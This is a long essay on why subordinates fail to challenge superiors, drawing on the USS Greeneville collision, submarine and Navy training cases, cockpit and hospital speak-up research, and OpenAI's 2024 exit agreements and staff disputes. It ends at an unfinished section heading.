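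Waddle's own orders required at least eight minutes of preparation for periscope depth. He told investigators that he knew Coen could not do it in five, but set that goal because Coen was slow and methodical. Coen thought the order unusual. He skipped the required briefing, where he, the sonar supervisor and Seacrest would have compared what they knew. He told the NTSB that he would normally never skip it, but the captain, the executive officer and other senior people were present. Their presence reassured him, although none of them was making the checks that would have taken place at the briefing.

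The shortened course mattered most. After high-speed turns disrupted the sonar display, Greeneville steadied on a new course at 13:31. The bearing to the Ehime Maru was changing by six degrees a minute, a clear sign of a close ship, but the operators had too little time to recognise it before Waddle turned again. That turn happened to put the submarine on a collision course, and the bearing stopped changing. The crew had nothing alarming to report partly because Waddle had not given them enough time to detect it. The NTSB calculated that two full three-minute legs would have produced a bearing change of about 50 degrees, compared with about 10 on the course he followed.

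Several men assumed that somebody else had checked. Lieutenant Commander Gerald Pfeifer, the executive officer, was in the sonar room and expected another leg. When he heard the order to go up, he assumed that Waddle and Coen had got what they needed from Seacrest. Seacrest heard Waddle say he had a "good feel" for the contacts and assumed that Waddle knew about S-14. Waddle thought there were only two ships and had not realised that one of them was new. Earlier, he had assumed that Coen was keeping track of the ships, but had not asked him. If any of these men had asked another what he knew, they might have discovered the misunderstanding.

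The sailors still knew how to ask such questions. At about the same time, Reyes, an off-duty sonar technician who was helping out, worried that a different ship was approaching. He went to the control room to ask Seacrest, was not satisfied with the answer, and raised it with Pfeifer. Pfeifer checked the displays, and they agreed that Greeneville's own speed had made the ship seem to approach. Reyes was mistaken, but he kept asking until the question was resolved, and nobody did that for S-13.

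### Haste, reputation and guests

Waddle's lunch with the first group of guests ran long, and the demonstrations began 46 minutes late. The navigator and Pfeifer each went to Waddle's cabin to point out that the ship was due near the harbour entrance at 14:00. Waddle, who was signing photographs for the guests, said the ship would have to be late. Pfeifer mentioned the time again during the maneuvers. The officers spoke up to the captain about the schedule that afternoon, and their reminders could only have encouraged him to hurry.

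Waddle told the court that he had not been in a rush, but according to the NTSB, he wrote in his 2003 autobiography that he had been, because the guests had a later appointment. The court had already concluded that he was rushing, and it called the "artificial urgency" he created a principal cause of the collision.

Waddle's crew admired him. He was charming, technically skilled and generous with praise, and sailors felt safer when he was in the control room. He also liked to run things himself. During the maneuvers he stood behind Coen and dictated courses, speeds and depths, which Coen repeated to the men at the controls. Seacrest called Coen "a mouthpiece". Nathman and colleagues concluded that the crew had failed to give enough forceful backup partly because his judgement had always brought them success.

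Two people had warned Waddle about this habit. In March 2000 the admiral commanding the Pacific submarine force told him to give his crew a chance to grow. In January 2001, a few weeks before the collision, the navigator told him that officers were losing valuable practice because he directed the ship himself. Waddle answered that they would learn by watching him do it correctly. The navigator had made a proper challenge, calmly and in good time, and he also spoke to Pfeifer, but Waddle was still giving the orders himself on 9 February.

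Some guests stood between Seacrest and the paper plot, and others blocked Coen's view of the fire control screens. Neither man asked them to move. Seacrest told the court that the guests had not interfered with his duties, but the court found that they had made it harder for him to pass information to Coen and Waddle. The NTSB added that Seacrest was reluctant to interrupt the captain, who was busy entertaining the guests.

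Captain Robert Brandhuber was the clearest case of someone holding back because of the guests. He was chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force and had come along as an escort. He thought events were moving "quicker than I would do it" but did not want to intervene in front of the crew and guests, and planned to raise the matter after the ship returned to port. As a passenger he had no authority over Waddle, but he didn't need any to tell him that the search looked short, and because he outranked Waddle, it was safer for him to say so than for anyone else. Admiral Fargo, who decided on the punishments, said that Brandhuber should have challenged the hurried periscope check, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service.

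The Navy punished people for what they had failed to do and say. An administrative hearing found Waddle guilty of dereliction of duty and negligently hazarding a vessel, and he retired that October. Seacrest went before a lower-level hearing for failing to report an approaching ship. Coen, Pfeifer, the sonar supervisor and the senior enlisted man aboard received admonishments, and Fargo recommended one for Brandhuber. The Navy then required the officers of every submarine to study the collision each year. Rules issued in 2003 require captains to keep guests from interfering with the ship's safe operation, and recommend moving them to the dining area while the crew prepares to go to periscope depth.

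### An order that USS Santa Fe could not obey

David Marquet took command of the submarine Santa Fe, which was based at Pearl Harbor like Greeneville, in January 1999. He had spent a year studying a different submarine before the Navy reassigned him at short notice. His book *Turn the Ship Around!* (2012) describes a drill early in his command. The crew was practising for a reactor shutdown and driving the ship with a small electric backup motor. To make the exercise harder, Marquet told the officer of the deck to go "ahead two-thirds".

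The officer repeated the order to the helmsman, who did nothing. Marquet asked what was wrong, and the helmsman told him that the motor had no such speed. An earlier submarine Marquet had served on did have one. Marquet asked the officer whether he had known the speed didn't exist on this submarine, and the officer said he had, but gave the order because the captain told him to.

The order did no harm because the speed it called for did not exist. But an officer who would pass on an impossible order might also pass on a dangerous one. Repeating the order aloud did not expose the error, because the officer repeated it accurately. The junior helmsman stopped the order from going further, but he explained the problem only when the captain asked.

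Marquet decided that he was as much the problem as the officer was. On a ship he did not know well, a crew trained to obey him would carry out his mistakes. He stopped giving most orders. Instead of asking permission to submerge, an officer would say, "Captain, I intend to submerge the ship," and explain why it was safe. Marquet would ask about anything missing and then agree. He kept the decision to fire weapons for himself. He gave chief petty officers, the senior enlisted supervisors, control over their sailors' leave. After an error with an electrical breaker, he had operators pause, say aloud what they were about to do and gesture towards the control before touching it. This gave anyone nearby a moment to object.

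The new wording requires an officer to give reasons, which he does not have to do when relaying the captain's order. If Coen had needed to explain to Waddle why it was safe to go up, he would have had to describe the ships nearby. Greeneville's rules already required almost the same thing, since the officer of the deck was supposed to report every contact and ask permission before going to periscope depth. Coen did not, and Waddle did not insist because he thought he already knew the answer. Marquet's method also depends on a captain who wants to hear the reasons.

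Most of the evidence that Marquet's approach worked comes from Marquet himself. He reports that re-enlistments rose from three in the year before he took over to 36 in the next, that the ship earned outstanding inspection marks, and that an unusual number of his officers went on to command submarines. The marks were given by Navy inspectors, so they don't rest only on his own judgment. But Santa Fe had been doing badly when he arrived, so it could have improved a lot under any competent new captain.

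Greeneville's record is a stronger reason for doubt. It too was among the leaders of the Pacific submarine force in keeping its sailors, and it consistently received above-average evaluations. A crew can evidently have high morale and good marks and still not correct its captain. The management writer Stephen Covey visited Santa Fe and praised what he saw in a foreword to the book, but visitors' impressions are weak evidence too. Greeneville's guests told the admiral who met them after the collision that the crew had operated the submarine very professionally. Counting how often sailors corrected officers before and after Marquet's changes would be a more convincing test. Marquet tells plausible stories of such corrections but doesn't report how often they happened.

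### Colleagues at Hampton and Charleston

On the submarine USS Hampton, sailors needed to correct colleagues they worked beside. The reactor laboratory sailors had to test the chemistry of the cooling water every day, because water with the wrong chemistry gradually corrodes the plant. The Associated Press reported in October 2007 that they had skipped the tests for more than a month that year and falsified the records to show the tests had been done.

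Inspectors found the false records in September, near the end of the submarine's deployment. The Navy said the reactor had remained safe. It disciplined one officer and five enlisted sailors, and then removed the captain, Commander Michael Portland, citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command.

Naval Reactors relies on several independent accounts of the same problem, but that could not help much here because the officers who reviewed the records, and anyone they reported to, were all using figures from the same few sailors. For the problem to come to light, one of those sailors had to speak up or an inspector had to compare the records with other evidence.

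The cheating in Charleston, South Carolina, involved many more people. Sailors who have served at sea go there to teach students on working reactors, and they must first pass examinations to qualify on the training plant. Early in 2014, someone offered a senior enlisted sailor the answers to one of these examinations. The sailor reported it, and the heads of the Navy and of Naval Reactors announced the case on 4 February.

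The Navy first estimated that 20 to 30 sailors had taken part in the cheating. By August its investigators had implicated 78 and believed it had gone on for at least seven years, according to the Associated Press. The Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and another ten were under criminal investigation. It had also removed the officer in charge of the training unit.

Loyalty and self-protection probably both contributed to seven years of silence among people of similar rank, which fear of a powerful superior does not explain. A report could end a friend's career, and anyone who had used the answers would have had to confess in order to report the others. Each new participant therefore left one fewer person who could safely come forward. The sailor who finally did so had just been offered the answers. A laboratory sailor on Hampton who had signed even one false entry would likewise have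 had to confess in order to report the others.

The Charleston case also shows that the Navy could act fast once a sailor spoke up. The sailor did not have to go to the press or argue with a reluctant commander. The Navy did not name the sailor publicly, and it is not known how colleagues treated that person afterwards.

### Whether the crews had learned to object

In these cases the Navy had taught people to speak up but they did not do it, and none of them could easily claim that they had never heard of the duty. Waddle's motto for Greeneville was "Safety, Efficiency, Backup", and sailors throughout the ship could recite it. The court judged the crew against "the degree of forceful backup that was required", which treats forceful backup as an existing duty. Seacrest was not a reactor operator and would not have gone through nuclear school, but Waddle, Pfeifer and Coen were officers in a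 force that sends its officers there. Those who cheated at Charleston were qualifying to teach new operators, whose first principle is supposed to be integrity.

When sailors did follow the duty to speak up, how much it helped depended on timing. Santa Fe's helmsman held back from carrying out the order before anything had moved. The Charleston sailor reported the cheating promptly after learning of it, but it had begun seven years earlier. On Greeneville, a warning at 13:40 would have been late by the Navy's standards but still early enough to save nine lives.

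The submarine USS Connecticut struck an uncharted underwater mountain in the South China Sea in October 2021. The Navy's investigation, which U.S. Pacific Fleet (2022) declassified the following April, blamed an accumulation of errors in navigation planning, the watch team's work and risk management. Such errors can include a failure to object, but people also make them when they have noticed nothing wrong. Unlike Greeneville, therefore, Connecticut is not an established case of silence.

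All of these cases became public because something went wrong. When a sailor says "wrong valve" in time, there is usually no investigation, so nobody can tell from the known failures how often forceful backup fails.

The Navy also had trouble detecting the problem in advance. A senior officer at the Pacific submarine force told the NTSB that the "superficial" signs on Greeneville had all looked good, with a clean boat and a cheerful crew that was proud of the ship. He thought a detailed study of how the crew worked would have revealed trouble coming. The squadron had not given the submarine a formal tactical examination since 1998. But Brandhuber was on board on the day of the accident, partly to evaluate the crew. He watched Waddle dictate every turn of the high-speed maneuvers through Coen and put a hand on Coen's shoulder to keep him from leaving his place, and he took this for good mentoring.

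## What experiments show about challenging a superior

Researchers have studied how often people challenge a superior, and what would make a silent person speak, mainly in airline cockpits and hospitals, where a junior pilot or doctor works beside a senior one whose mistake could kill somebody. Accounts of single accidents cannot answer these questions, so researchers have surveyed crews, staged mistakes in simulators and reviewed recordings of real crashes. The results do not always agree, partly because what people say they would do does not reliably predict what they do.

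### Errors that nobody challenged in the cockpit

An airliner's captain is in command, but the captain and first officer usually take turns flying. The pilot who is not flying should watch for the other's mistakes. The NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the agency had held the crew at least partly responsible. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or object to someone else's mistake. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

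Pilots let some kinds of mistake pass much more often than others. The table gives the four commonest kinds of unchallenged error.

| Type of error | Errors made | Left unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure | 73 | 11 | 15% |

Captains made 49 of the 51 wrong tactical decisions, which are choices such as whether to abandon a landing that is going badly. A first officer can point to a switch the captain has forgotten, and the mistake is indisputable. But telling the captain to abandon a landing criticises the captain's judgement. It is also hard to know when to speak up. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged decisions, the captain's error was to do nothing, and there is no exact moment when doing nothing becomes a mistake. A first officer can keep waiting in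 the hope that the captain is about to act.

More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the two pilots had never flown together before that day.

The investigators could not tell from the records whether a first officer had missed the captain's error or had seen it and kept quiet. These two problems need different remedies, because assertiveness training does not help a pilot who has not noticed the error. The sample also leaves out every flight on which a challenge worked.

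Cockpit voice recordings give more direct evidence of what people noticed. For *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) collected transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Their assistants went through 14,128 turns of conversation among captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked every turn in which somebody raised a hazard. Somebody raised one in 170 of the 172 accidents. Noort and colleagues concluded that silence cannot be assumed to be the usual problem.

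Their definition was broad, however, and covered captains' remarks as well as juniors'. It included a co-pilot's "lot of birds here", spoken shortly before a fatal bird strike. The figure of 170 accidents out of 172 therefore does not mean that 170 captains were told they were making a mistake.

In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or dismissed a colleague's concern. On one cargo flight, the engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed while the captain was busy looking for a strobe light on the ground, and the aircraft stalled. Members of crews that listened badly also raised fewer hazards, especially junior members. The link was weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation between accidents, but it appeared even among people who had every reason to keep speaking up because their own lives were in danger.

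### Hints and commands

A first officer may challenge a captain too mildly to be effective. Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight written scenarios and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one, the aircraft is heading for a thunderstorm and the other pilot, who is flying, has not changed course. Captains read a version in which the first officer was making the mistake, and first officers read one in which the captain was.

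Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that captains mostly wrote commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly wrote hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a return is an echo on the weather radar). Fischer and Orasanu (1999) point out that a hint names a problem without specifying what to do about it, so it puts the captain under less obligation to act. When the scenario was more dangerous, first officers became more direct, but hints were still their most common choice.

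The researchers repeated the exercise with 376 pilots from three European countries. The gap between ranks was narrower among these pilots, and in one group first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. A smaller comparison with 28 American women found that rank affected the wording and gender did not, although women more often gave a reason along with a direct request.

In a further test, 63 pilots rated how well different wordings would work. They rated commands lower than statements of what the crew needed to do, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now." Adding a reason raised the ratings. The reactor operator in the earlier example says something similar on the second attempt, when the objection comes with a recommended action. The pilots also rated hints highly, which fits less well with the accident record. However, they were reading at leisure and knew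 each sentence was meant as a correction. A captain searching for a runway may hear a hint about airspeed as a passing remark.

All of this evidence comes from what pilots wrote on paper. In a real cockpit, with noise, fatigue and the captain beside them, first officers may be even milder, or fear may make them blunter.

### Why aircrew stay silent

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 crew members at a European airline about occasions when they had something to say about safety. They had kept quiet on half of those occasions. First officers and pursers (the senior flight attendants) stayed silent most often, and captains least.

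An aviation blog's summary of the tables, *Speaking Up?* (2017), gives the detail. On a scale from 0 (never speaking up) to 100 (always), captains averaged 87, ordinary flight attendants 58, first officers 31 and pursers 28. People could give several reasons for the silence they remembered:

| Reason | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
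| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |

A ban on retaliation would address the flight attendants' main worry. It would do less for first officers, who were more afraid of damaging their relationship with the captain or expected to be ignored. Most pursers, who run the cabin and have to get the flight out on time, blamed that time pressure for their silence. Ordinary flight attendants, the most junior of the four groups, spoke up about twice as often as the pursers who supervised them.

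Other surveys have found similar results. Most of the pilots surveyed for *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) said that as first officers they had hesitated to share safety information or had been silenced after sharing it. In American hospitals, trainee doctors are much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or a peer, according to Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?*. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, reports that 53% of those who see a mistake in patient care confront the person who made it and fully explain their concern.

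Surveys depend on memory, and people may remember their silence as more reasonable than it was. They also cannot report hazards they never noticed.

### A surgeon's manner

An experiment can show whether a superior's behaviour causes subordinates to stay silent. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, Salazar and colleagues (2014) used a keyhole surgery simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it. They then randomly split the students into two groups, and each student assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube.

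The surgeon followed an encouraging script with 28 of the students, using lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same. At a set point, the surgeon told each student to cut without burning. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

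In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. Personality tests, sex and stage of training did not explain the difference. Because students were assigned to the groups at random and the mistake was identical, the surgeon's manner almost certainly caused it. The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it cannot show whether the rude surgeon silenced students who would normally have spoken or the kind one drew out students who normally would not. Five students in the encouraged group cut anyway, even after hearing that their opinion mattered.

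A similar experiment had a different result. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) put residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, into a simulated emergency with a patient's airway. A senior anaesthetist made wrong decisions, acting hierarchically with some residents and inclusively with others. The style made no significant difference to how readily residents challenged the anaesthetist.

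Several things might explain the conflict. Medical students may depend more on a surgeon's cues than residents do, since they know less. In an airway emergency, the patient may be minutes from brain damage, and that urgency may stop people from thinking about the senior doctor's manner. Salazar's discouraging surgeon also told students not to ask questions, which is stronger than being distant or formal. The safest reading is that a superior who forbids questions will get fewer from beginners. It is uncertain how much a pleasant manner alone achieves with more experienced staff.

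### Psychological safety and a duty to speak

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without being humiliated or punished. In *Dangerous Silence*, a chapter drawn mainly from high-risk industries, she describes workplaces where people see something physically unsafe and are afraid to report it. Salazar's two scripts can be read as a quick way to raise or lower psychological safety for one operation.

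Psychological safety concerns what people expect to happen to them if they speak, while forceful backup obliges them to speak even if they expect a bad reception. A sailor can know this duty and still dread the officer's temper. In a relaxed research group, anyone may be free to object but also free to say nothing, so an engineer with a doubt may not mention it.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Seacrest, on USS Greeneville, trusted the captain more than his own figures, and a friendlier captain probably would not have changed that.

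A duty to object may make objecting less awkward, because a remark that everyone has to make is less of a personal criticism. This is plausible, but Salazar and colleagues did not test it. They would have needed a third group, in which the surgeon told students that they must stop him if he made a mistake.

### Training people to challenge

Airlines began teaching crew resource management in the early 1980s. It trains crews to use everyone's knowledge, and covers briefings, communication and shared decisions as well as challenging mistakes. One technique for challenging mistakes is the two-challenge rule, under which a first officer who has questioned the captain twice without getting an adequate answer takes over the controls. Some versions also provide wording that escalates from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" and then to "I believe the situation is unsafe."

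Hospitals have borrowed the rule but disagree about whether a trainee should ever take over from a senior doctor. A contributor to KevinMD (2013), a medical website, suggests calling in another senior person who can intervene. The trainee would then escalate at the second challenge rather than taking over, which is closer to a reactor operator telephoning the engineer officer.

Training changes attitudes more easily than behaviour. At University Hospital Galway in Ireland, 110 newly qualified doctors watched films of senior physicians describing times they had struggled to be assertive. The doctors liked the course, learned from it and showed some signs of a better attitude to speaking up, but their behaviour did not change, according to *Study: Training May Improve Attitudes on Speaking Up About Patient Safety* in Becker's Hospital Review.

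Simulations give mixed results. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than residents who had received only general teamwork training. This suggests that people need to practise objecting, and that a lecture on good communication is a poor substitute.

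The least encouraging trial, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016), randomly assigned experienced anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to attend a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them something to object to. The 35 who had already attended the workshop did no better in any of the three events than the 36 who had not. Fifty minutes may be too little to change habits formed over years of practice. When asked what had held them back, participants most often gave reasons that included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. Having a set form of words and getting a second opinion both helped.

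Reviews of the hospital research are similarly pessimistic. Okuyama and colleagues (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which training improved what young doctors did, and three that showed only that more people felt able to speak up. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, call the results of such programmes disappointing and blame a professional culture that does not support them. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (2026) starts from the observation that it is still difficult to get health workers to speak up after many attempts to train them.

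The figures for crew resource management as a whole look better. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 16 evaluations. Trainees rated the courses at about 4 out of 5. The training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge. But a crew can also behave better by holding a proper briefing or dividing the work sensibly, so a large effect on behaviour does not necessarily mean that first officers challenged captains more. O'Connor and colleagues also complained that researchers often left out the data needed to calculate an effect.

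### Whether the training has prevented accidents

Crashes are so rare that nobody has run a trial large enough to show whether crew resource management training reduces them. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 evaluations in aviation, medicine and other fields, describes the training's true impact as still undetermined. The remaining option is to compare accidents before and after the training began.

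The Navy's aviators are the closest case to the submarine force. They began training in crew resource management in the late 1980s. *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps* (1999) covers the most serious accidents to Navy tactical jets and helicopters between 1990 and 1996. Of the accidents that involved human factors among the aircrew, about 56% included at least one failure of crew resource management, much the same proportion as before the training. This does not prove that the training failed, since the proportion could stay level while the total number of accidents fell. But the proportion would probably have fallen if the training had been especially good at preventing these failures.

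Airlines kept having such accidents too. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reviewed 169 accidents involving the largest US airlines from 1983 to 1995 and judged that pilots had contributed to about 30%. In at least a third of these, the pilots had not properly used crew resource management. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to abandon an approach, the NTSB called for exercises that teach first officers to voice their concerns assertively. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the same recommendation called for teaching captains to support them.

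Noort and colleagues found that crews in the cockpit recordings raised hazards less often after about 1981, when the training began to spread. They favor the explanation that captains had started to listen, so nobody needed to repeat a warning. Another possible explanation is that crews who listened well avoided accidents and so never entered the sample. The evidence for better listening is shaky. The article reports a p value below 0.001 for the improvement, but the test statistic it prints (F = 1.685, with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom) would not be significant, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

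### From a cockpit to a dispute that lasts months

In the simulations, the experimenters had planted a real mistake, and Salazar's students had just learned to burn before cutting. An engineer who thinks an AI model is too dangerous to release seldom has such a clear mistake to point to. The executives may have drawn a different conclusion from the same test results, and it may take months to find out who was right, if anyone ever does. Uncertainty held back experienced anaesthetists with a single patient in front of them, and there is no reason to think it holds back engineers less.

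The NTSB's distinction between procedures and decisions applies to AI labs better than any of the percentages do. An engineer who finds that somebody has skipped a required test can point to the requirement, just as a first officer can point to a switch. An engineer who argues that the company is moving too fast is challenging its leaders' judgement, and there is rarely an obvious moment when someone has to do that. The hope that someone senior is about to act may keep a first officer quiet for half a minute, but it can keep an engineer quiet until the product is out.

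The danger also falls on different people. A captain who ignores a warning will die in the same crash as the first officer, so both have a strong reason to resolve the disagreement. Lab staff who object to a release mostly risk their jobs and friendships, while the harm they fear would fall largely on strangers, perhaps years later. The pressure that airlines put on pilots between flights may be a better comparison. Travel Tomorrow reports that in a 2014 Ghent University survey, 82% of pilots felt they could adapt instructions for safety reasons. In the university's 2025 survey, the figure was 50%, and as many as 30% hesitated to change safety decisions because it might damage their careers. The samples may not be strictly comparable, but these pilots were describing an ongoing relationship with an employer, as AI researchers have.

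A long dispute does give the speaker time to check the facts, find a colleague who agrees and put the argument in writing. Raemer's anaesthetists named a second opinion as one of the things that helped them. An engineer has no controls to seize, but the two-challenge rule could be adapted as the hospitals suggest, so that the matter goes to someone more senior after an unsatisfactory answer to a second objection. The rule would have to set a deadline for the answer, since an executive could otherwise leave an objection open for weeks without rejecting it.

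A senior person's response to being challenged probably matters more over months than over minutes, because there are more occasions to discourage the next objection. Yet most training has gone to subordinates. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (2022), researchers had obstetricians play themselves in a simulation and make deliberate mistakes in front of their teams, then interviewed 12 of them. The researchers argue that their field has relied too much on junior staff to be brave and has neglected how leaders keep them quiet.

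Formal channels can relieve some of that burden, but they are slower. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a review which found that nurses in East Asian hospitals with strong hierarchies preferred filing a report to speaking directly to the person concerned. A report comes too late for a patient on the operating table, but one about an AI model months from release could still arrive in time if someone with the power to delay the release reads it.

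## OpenAI in 2024: exit agreements, a security memo and an open letter

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI usually signed a contract that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the contract existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former staff who stayed silent had complaints. That spring, one researcher refused to sign, another lost his job after warning the board about security, and the joint head of a safety team resigned in open disagreement with the company's leaders. By July, whistleblowers had gone to a federal regulator and Congress.

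### The price of refusing to sign

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids a person to criticise a company. Employers often pay departing staff extra to sign one. OpenAI instead threatened to take away what its staff had already earned. Much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, after they have worked for a set time. Vox (2024) reported on 17 May that departing staff who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars for many of them.

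Vox published the documents five days later. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI's representatives resisted when people asked for another week or two to get advice. After one man refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity. It instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that a private company arranges so that staff can turn their shares into cash. That would have left him with almost no way to sell his shares.

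An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they went to work next. An employment lawyer in California called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Employees can normally criticise a company more safely after they leave, because it can no longer fire them. OpenAI's exit terms removed much of that safety. They also kept the pressure secret, since a former employee who explained why he was keeping quiet would have broken the agreement.

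### Kokotajlo keeps his right to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years on governance and safety, mainly forecasting how AI would develop. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. On 11 May he confirmed there that he had not signed the exit agreement, and that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders at AI companies find advice. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, although he was not yet sure what he would say.

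Kokotajlo had raised his worries inside the company first. He told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" in 2023. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Vox's first article. The next day, 18 May, Altman posted an apology. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

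Vox's documents make these explanations hard to accept as they stand. Kwon had signed the separation letter that contained the threat. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, which allowed the company to cancel a former employee's equity or block its sale. His signature shows that he had access to these terms more than a year before he apologised, though he may not have read them.

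Todor Markov, a former colleague of Altman's, told a federal court in April 2025 that Altman had lied directly to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how far he was involved in them, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the signed papers are stronger evidence.

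On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and removed the ban from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, but only five have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them. The number released is probably much higher, because most people have no reason to announce it.

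The terms had been in place for at least five years, and OpenAI withdrew them 12 days after Kokotajlo's comment. He had been willing to lose the money, but the company's new promise allowed him to keep it. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal much of the evidence for it.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

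Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. He first shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, who mostly told him it was helpful. After what he called a major security incident some weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members.

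In a June 2024 podcast interview, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that as a result, board members pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, the leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* adds, from the same interview, that the department had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

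OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, quoted by NDTV, said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timetable.

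He also said that a company lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. But Aschenbrenner claims that when OpenAI fired him, it told him he would have received only a warning for the document if he had not already sent the memo.

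Both accounts could be true. If an employee has already been warned once, an employer may dismiss them for a second offence that would otherwise lead only to another warning. OpenAI could then name the document as the offence, and Aschenbrenner could say he was fired because of the memo. But that requires OpenAI to have treated writing to the board as a first offence, which would deter other employees from doing the same. The written warning would help to settle the matter, but neither side has published it.

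The two sides may also be describing different incidents, or one of them may have the dates wrong. Fortune (2024) links the memo to a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, a breach that the company disclosed to staff in April 2023 but not to the public or the FBI. In remarks that CryptoSlate quotes at greater length, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident he describes happened after the memo, when he was already an employee.

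By his own account, Aschenbrenner did roughly what the Navy teaches. He put the problem in writing, took it to people above him, and escalated when events seemed to confirm it. But at Naval Reactors, letters to the Director are routine, and even the managers they embarrass expect them. OpenAI's leaders seem to have seen the memo as a breach of trust.

### Why Leike resigned

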